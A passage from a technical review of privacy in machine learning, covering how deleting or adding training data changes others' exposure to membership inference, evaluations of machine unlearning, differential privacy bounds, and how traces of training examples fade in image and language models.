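A privacy audit therefore describes the risk in one dataset. If a hospital tells a patient that attacks on their record fail, this can stop being true when other patients withdraw, even though the patient's own record has not changed. Carlini and colleagues conclude that developers need to repeat audits whenever the data changes, and that even then a low score can give false reassurance.

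Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people rights to have their data deleted, and the people an audit identifies as most at risk have the strongest reason to ask. Removing their data can expose people whose data remains. Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone arranges the deletion of the records that hide a chosen person. The attacker would need a way to trigger those deletions and a good estimate of which records hide that person.

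A developer might also decide not to delete a record because attacks on it already fail. Deleting other records later could make that record detectable, revealing that the model still depends on data it was supposed to forget.

*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) draws a more optimistic conclusion. Since overall risk still falls after removal, it proposes repeatedly deleting the most vulnerable records, which it identifies with little computation from how much each record's loss varies during training. Repeated deletion could lower the average risk, but in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, gradual deletion worked no better than deleting the same number of records at once. It also doesn't protect the people whose records remain and become more vulnerable as others are removed.

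### Tests of machine unlearning

Retraining after every deletion request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which try to remove an example's influence from a trained model. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods. They trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different random sets of 200 images from a single class. They used a version of LiRA to compare the privacy risk to the remaining images of that class before and after unlearning.

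With two leading methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the risk rose for more than half of the remaining images, and with another method, NegGrad+, it rose for nearly 70%. These shares include small increases, so they do not measure how much privacy the typical image lost. The likely cause also differs from the onion effect. Many unlearning methods train further on the remaining data, which can make a model memorize it more strongly even if the deleted images were not protecting it.

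*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) compared three unlearning methods on four datasets. SFTC made the remaining data easier to detect, but SCRUB had little effect on it, which disagrees with Hayes and colleagues' result for SCRUB. Different attacks may partly explain the disagreement, because Hayes and colleagues fitted a separate attack to each example, which can detect changes that a single attack classifier for all examples misses.

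Full retraining is a cleaner test of the onion effect because it involves no extra training on the remaining data. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report that the effect extends to the remaining data as a whole. On CIFAR-10, an attack called ML-leaks labeled 80% of the remaining images as members before retraining and 91% or 93% afterward (two of the paper's tables give different figures). The share also rose with four other unlearning methods. But these are true-positive rates, reported without matching false-positive rates. An attack that labeled more images as members, whether or not they were, would produce the same increase, so the result is weak evidence of greater risk.

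Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, measured balanced accuracy, which accounts for false positives, and found a much smaller change. After they deleted 5% of the training data and retrained, an attack based on the model's confidence improved from 82.2% to 83.3% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 84.2% to 85.8% on another. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that deleting random images has little effect.

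The greater danger in their experiments was an attacker who could query both the old model and the new one. Confidence in the correct label stayed fairly stable for images in both training sets and changed more for images in neither. An attack that used this change in confidence reached accuracies of 91.4% and 93.9%. So a deletion can expose the remaining people even when the new model alone reveals little more than the old one. The person who requested the deletion is well placed to make this comparison because they had a reason to query both models.

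### Personal information in language models

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the onion effect in language models, described in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts and recorded which training addresses it produced. After deleting the addresses it had produced from the data, they fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test.

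After the first deletion, the model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced new ones. By the fourth round, the same prompts produced no new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction from the start, since the first model predicted them about as well as those it had produced. Random variation in training does not explain the result, because the models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than any of the five models that Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the unchanged data.

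Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas random deletion had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore confirms that deleting some people's data can expose others in a language model, but it is less clear whether the effect depends on deleting the most vulnerable. The two studies also measured different things. The language model study recorded whether each address appeared in response to the prompts, so a slight change in the model could reveal an address that was already close to extraction. Such changes barely affect an attack rate averaged over thousands of images, as in the CIFAR-10 study.

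Adding data also increased the risk to addresses already in the training set. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses, with each dataset containing all the smaller ones. They compared each model with every model trained on more addresses, counting only addresses that both had trained on. The model with more data revealed more of these shared addresses in 41 of 45 comparisons, and in one case about 7.5 times as many. The 45 comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent experiments would.

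Adding similar text to these models' training data can expose a person's data instead of protecting it. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When they removed later passages that shared names with these addresses and repeated that stretch of training, only ten of the addresses were still extractable.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found a related problem with canaries, artificial records that auditors insert to test for memorization. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on emails that contained secret four-digit codes, and measured how highly the model ranked the right code among all 10,000 possibilities. When every canary appeared twice, the ranks were no better than for codes the model had never seen. When other canaries appeared up to 64 times, those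 that appeared twice ranked well above that level. The second dataset also contained more canary appearances in total, so the model was trained more on producing codes. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same canary, repeated equally often, depending on how often other canaries appeared.

### Why the differential privacy bound survives deletions

DP avoids the problem because its guarantee covers every pair of neighboring datasets. Suppose a developer deletes a set of records R from a dataset S and retrains with the same ε. For any remaining record z, S without R and S without both R and z are still neighbors, so the limit on an attack's advantage against z is the same as before the deletion. Under pure DP with ε = 1, that limit is 0.46.

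The actual risk to z can still rise, but only up to this limit. At ε = 8 the limit is so close to 1 that the guarantee no longer rules out a large onion effect. The limit is also higher for an attacker with access to both the old and new models. Under pure DP the two values of ε add up, so two models with ε = 1 each give a limit of 0.76 instead of 0.46.

In practice, strong protection made models much less accurate. DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of the two-model attack by Xue and colleagues to between 51% and 53%, but it also reduced the models' own accuracy by 33% to 43%. When Fu and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD at ε = 5 reduced it to roughly the level of guessing, while test accuracy fell from 68% to 50%.

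The guarantee also covers only the training, not the choice of which records to delete. If a developer deletes the records with the worst audit scores, that choice depends on everyone's data, including z. Leaving z out could change which other records the developer deletes, and then the two training sets would differ by more than one record. To keep the original guarantee, the developer must choose the deletions without using the private data, or make the choice differentially private and count its ε in the total.

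## Forgetting: how the traces of an example fade during training

An example's privacy risk can also change while the dataset stays the same, because a model learns from one small batch at a time. Thousands of updates on other data may follow an example before the developer releases the model. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured how much harder these later updates make it to detect that the example was in the training data.

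"Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples" defines forgetting by the success rate of an attack. A training algorithm forgets an example to level α after k steps if a given attack, run k steps after the algorithm last used the example, has a success rate of at most α. If success is measured by balanced accuracy, α = 50% means complete forgetting against that attack. Differential privacy (DP) is a stronger requirement because it limits the success of every attack from k = 0 onward.

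Researchers also use "forgetting" in other senses. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of skill at a whole task after training on a different one. A model can lose the skill while keeping detectable traces of individual examples, or the reverse. Machine unlearning is deliberate and aims to make every attack fail, whereas the forgetting discussed here happens without intervention.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often each example went from correctly classified to misclassified during training. CIFAR-10 images that they deliberately mislabeled made this switch most often. Jagielski and colleagues found that models forget hard examples most slowly. The two results are compatible because a model can misclassify an example and still give its label more confidence than it would have without training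 on it. In one test on ImageNet, accuracy on a set of inserted images had leveled off after 20,000 steps, as if the model had forgotten them, but a membership attack still had a precision of about 70%.

### Two test procedures

Jagielski and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same ordinary data and gave one of each pair some extra examples, chosen to be hard to learn without memorizing. They then continued training both models on the ordinary data alone and attacked them at intervals to see which had received the extra examples. The two versions of the test differ in when the extra examples appear:

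- POISON mixes them into the training set from the start and removes them after a set number of steps. This resembles pretraining on sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else.
- INJECT trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, updates the model on the extra examples one or more times, and then returns to the ordinary data. It suits very large datasets that a model passes through only once or a few times.

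For image classifiers they used membership inference, calibrated for each example. For speech and language models they used canaries and measured exposure:

exposure = log₂|C| − log₂(rank).

Here C is the set of all secrets the canary could have contained, and rank is the true secret's position when the candidates are sorted from lowest loss to highest. Exposure falls by one each time the rank doubles, so with 10,000 possible four-digit codes, a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1.

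### How fast the traces faded

On ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues injected ten copies of each extra image at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data, about 5,000 steps). Attack precision stayed very high for several epochs and fell to about 65% after ten, compared with 50% for guessing. At the 10% false-positive rate they used, 65% precision means the attack still caught about 19% of the extra images. Pure DP with an ε of about 0.6 would permit an attack this successful.

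For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the canaries were computer-generated recordings of random words. The researchers put 20 copies of some canaries in the training set, and the model trained on these copies many times before the researchers removed them at step 50,000. Over the next 10,000 steps, the exposure of these canaries fell from 14.0 to 5.6, making them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, their exposure was about 2, slightly above that of canaries the model had never trained on.

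In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure returned to the baseline of 1 within 10,000 steps, even for heavily repeated canaries. But exposure had only reached about 2, so the model had memorized little before it started forgetting.

Repetition and difficulty had the largest effects. Precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% with ten copies of each ImageNet image, but was already below that level after 200 steps with one copy. Hard images, those with a high loss under a fully trained model, also took longer to fade than easy ones.

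Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, partway through training affected how fast images faded. In the ImageNet runs, it fell by a factor of ten at epoch 60. Images injected just before the drop faded much more slowly, because their own update was ten times as large as the ones that followed. Images injected just after the drop faded unusually fast for about two epochs, perhaps because the model was less stable then. Using a different learning rate for the whole run had little effect.

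### When the trace remains

Some models never forget their training examples. Jagielski and colleagues constructed such a case with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its points. They asked for two clusters in data with three groups, centered at −1, 0.03 and 1, so the middle group had to join one of its neighbors.

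The first round of data contains ten points from each outer group and, in the IN case, one outlier from the middle group at −0.01. The outlier is slightly closer to −1 than to 1, so it joins the left cluster and pulls that center to about −0.91. This moves the border between the clusters from about 0 to about 0.045. When 100 points from each group then arrive, most of the middle group falls left of the border and joins the left cluster, whereas without the outlier most of it falls on the right. Both arrangements are stable, so more data does not move the middle group to the other cluster. Over 200 trials, an attacker could tell from the clusters whether the outlier had been present with 97% accuracy and no false positives.

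The trace lasts because the k-means loss is non-convex. It has several low points, and one example can decide which of them training reaches. Neural networks also have non-convex losses, but the attacks on them apparently could not exploit this.

An example can also remain detectable if the attacker knows the starting weights, the full training set and the order of the batches, because they can then repeat the training with and without the example and see which result matches the released model. Jagielski and colleagues tried this with a simple classifier for images of clothing. For examples used in epoch 5, the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 more epochs (a figure caption in the paper gives perfect accuracy after 45). They attribute the errors to small unpredictable differences in GPU arithmetic. An attacker without this knowledge had steadily less success as training continued.

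This comparison also shows the main limitation of measuring forgetting with attacks. An attack can fail while the trace is still in the model, as the weaker attack did here. Jagielski and colleagues expect the same trends with stronger attacks, and on ImageNet they gave the attacker a copy of the model from just before the injection, which a real attacker would rarely have. Their curves still apply only to the attacks they tested, and a different attack might detect a trace that those missed.

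### Why random sampling helps

Jagielski and colleagues explain the role of randomness with a model whose only parameter, θ, estimates the average of some data. A training step on an example x changes θ to (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx, where the learning rate η is between 0 and ½. Suppose two runs start from the same θ, the first trains on v and the second on −v, and both then take k more steps on other data.

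If the later data is the same in both runs, the gap between the two estimates is multiplied by 1 − 2η at each step, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. An attacker who knows that data can therefore always tell the runs apart. If the later examples are random and unknown to the attacker, θ also varies by chance, and this variation eventually hides the gap because it does not shrink.

The size of the remaining difference can be measured by the Rényi divergence, which is 0 when two distributions P and Q are identical. For an order α above 1 (no longer the attack's success level), it is

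D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1),

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. If the later examples come from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the divergence between the two models after k steps is at most

(2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The factor vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger for more unusual examples. In one dimension, it is the square of the number of standard deviations between v and zero, so a value of 100 means that v and −v are each ten standard deviations from zero. For a value of 100 and α = 2, the bound is 0.4 after 1,000 steps and 0.04 after 10,000. Since both distributions are normal with the same covariance, these bounds limit an attack's advantage to about 0.25 and 0.08, respectively.

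The bound is loose for most learning rates because it must hold for extremely small ones, which erase the gap slowly. With η = 0.001, the exact divergence after 1,000 steps is about 0.03. Real networks are much more complicated than this model, but in the experiments, as in the bound, traces fade with more steps and unusual examples take longer to forget.

### A guarantee for examples used early

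Differential privacy research had already produced a guarantee of this kind. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, analyzed training that uses each of n records once, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each gradient, and publishes only the final model. They assumed that the loss is convex and smooth, that no gradient is longer than L, and that the learning rate is not too large. Replacing the t-th record then changes the distribution of the final model by a Rényi divergence of at most

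2αL² / (σ²(n + 1 − t)).

The limit for the first record is 1/n of the limit for the last. This is because, under these assumptions, a gradient step never moves two models farther apart, so the gap caused by one record cannot grow, and each later addition of noise can hide part of it. If m additions each hide 1/m of the gap, each contributes an amount proportional to 1/m² to the divergence, so their total contribution is proportional to 1/m.

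The order of the records need not be random or secret, so a developer could train on private records first and finish with public data that needs no protection. Unlike an experiment that tests particular attacks, this result applies to every attacker who sees only the final model.

*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) showed that, for convex loss functions, the total privacy loss eventually stops growing, however long training continues. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) obtained a similar result under a stronger convexity assumption and left non-convex loss functions as an open problem.

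For non-convex losses, the evidence that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy is mostly negative. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss for which hiding them gives no extra protection. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, let the attacker choose the gradients that the target example contributes. When the target contributed at every step, hiding the intermediate models did not help.

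When an example contributed only at the first step, the attacker could also design the training loss so that later gradients would reinforce that first push. With batches that were large relative to the noise, the trace did not fade. With small batches it faded, but the privacy loss leveled off above zero instead of approaching zero as it does in the convex case. These are worst cases, and a real dataset may never produce such a training loss, but they rule out a general guarantee that DP-SGD forgets early examples in neural networks.

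### Timing in language models

Recent experiments with language models confirm that traces fade, but also show that text seen early is not always the safest. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions at different stages of pretraining, using models with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The final model showed no memorization of the text when it appeared only in the first quarter of training. A model trained on the text only in the last quarter memorized more of it than one trained on it throughout.

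Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. They note that their tests give only lower bounds on memorization. In a larger model, for example, Wikipedia passages repeated four times had a measurably lower loss, but the model did not reproduce passages verbatim more often until they were repeated 16 times.

Their advice may not hold when the learning rate falls during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, on questions from bank customers and included each canary eight times. The table shows the median exposure, out of a maximum of 13.29.

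| Position of the canaries | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The latest canaries were the most exposed when the learning rate was constant, but the least exposed when it decayed, because the updates near the end were then too small to leave much of a trace.

The two effects can also cancel out. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, another open model. They matched documents in pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They compared this run with the original, which lacked the inserted documents, and measured how much more the log-likelihood per token rose for the inserted document than for its partner.

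Copies of the model saved during training show that this effect faded, and that it faded more for documents inserted early. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had a peak effect of 0.084, of which 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after update 20,000, when the learning rate was much lower, peaked at only 0.022 but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended near 0.018, so the final model alone would suggest that nothing had been forgotten. Averaged over all the documents, 68% of the peak was left after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true shares are probably lower, because the first measurement came about 500 updates after insertion on average and missed the highest point.

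Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, erased much less. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through OLMo's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. So a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning will remove the traces of pretraining data.

### Repetition in language models

*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, suggests that most text in large training runs leaves no detectable trace. This suggestion is based largely on studies of verbatim memorization. Banaei and colleagues used a more sensitive test and found that a single exposure raised the likelihood of the inserted document more than that of its paired document in 85% of pairs. The average effect was too small to identify most individual documents. Even with the original run for comparison, an attack using one threshold for all documents had a true positive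 rate of 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 for one to 0.73 for 32. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one exposure to 41% for four and 79% for eight. The figures for repeated papers are imprecise because they come from only about 100 pairs at each exposure level.

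In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied text that the finished Pythia models, another open family, can reproduce word for word. They simulated training steps at saved points and found that updates on other data tended to weaken memorization of sequences that had appeared more than five times. Memorized sequences that had appeared five times or fewer were mostly unaffected. Frequent repetition may therefore be necessary to keep some text memorized, while other text lasts without it. But the rare sequences in this sample are the ones that survived to the end of training, so they provide little evidence about how quickly models forget rare text in general.
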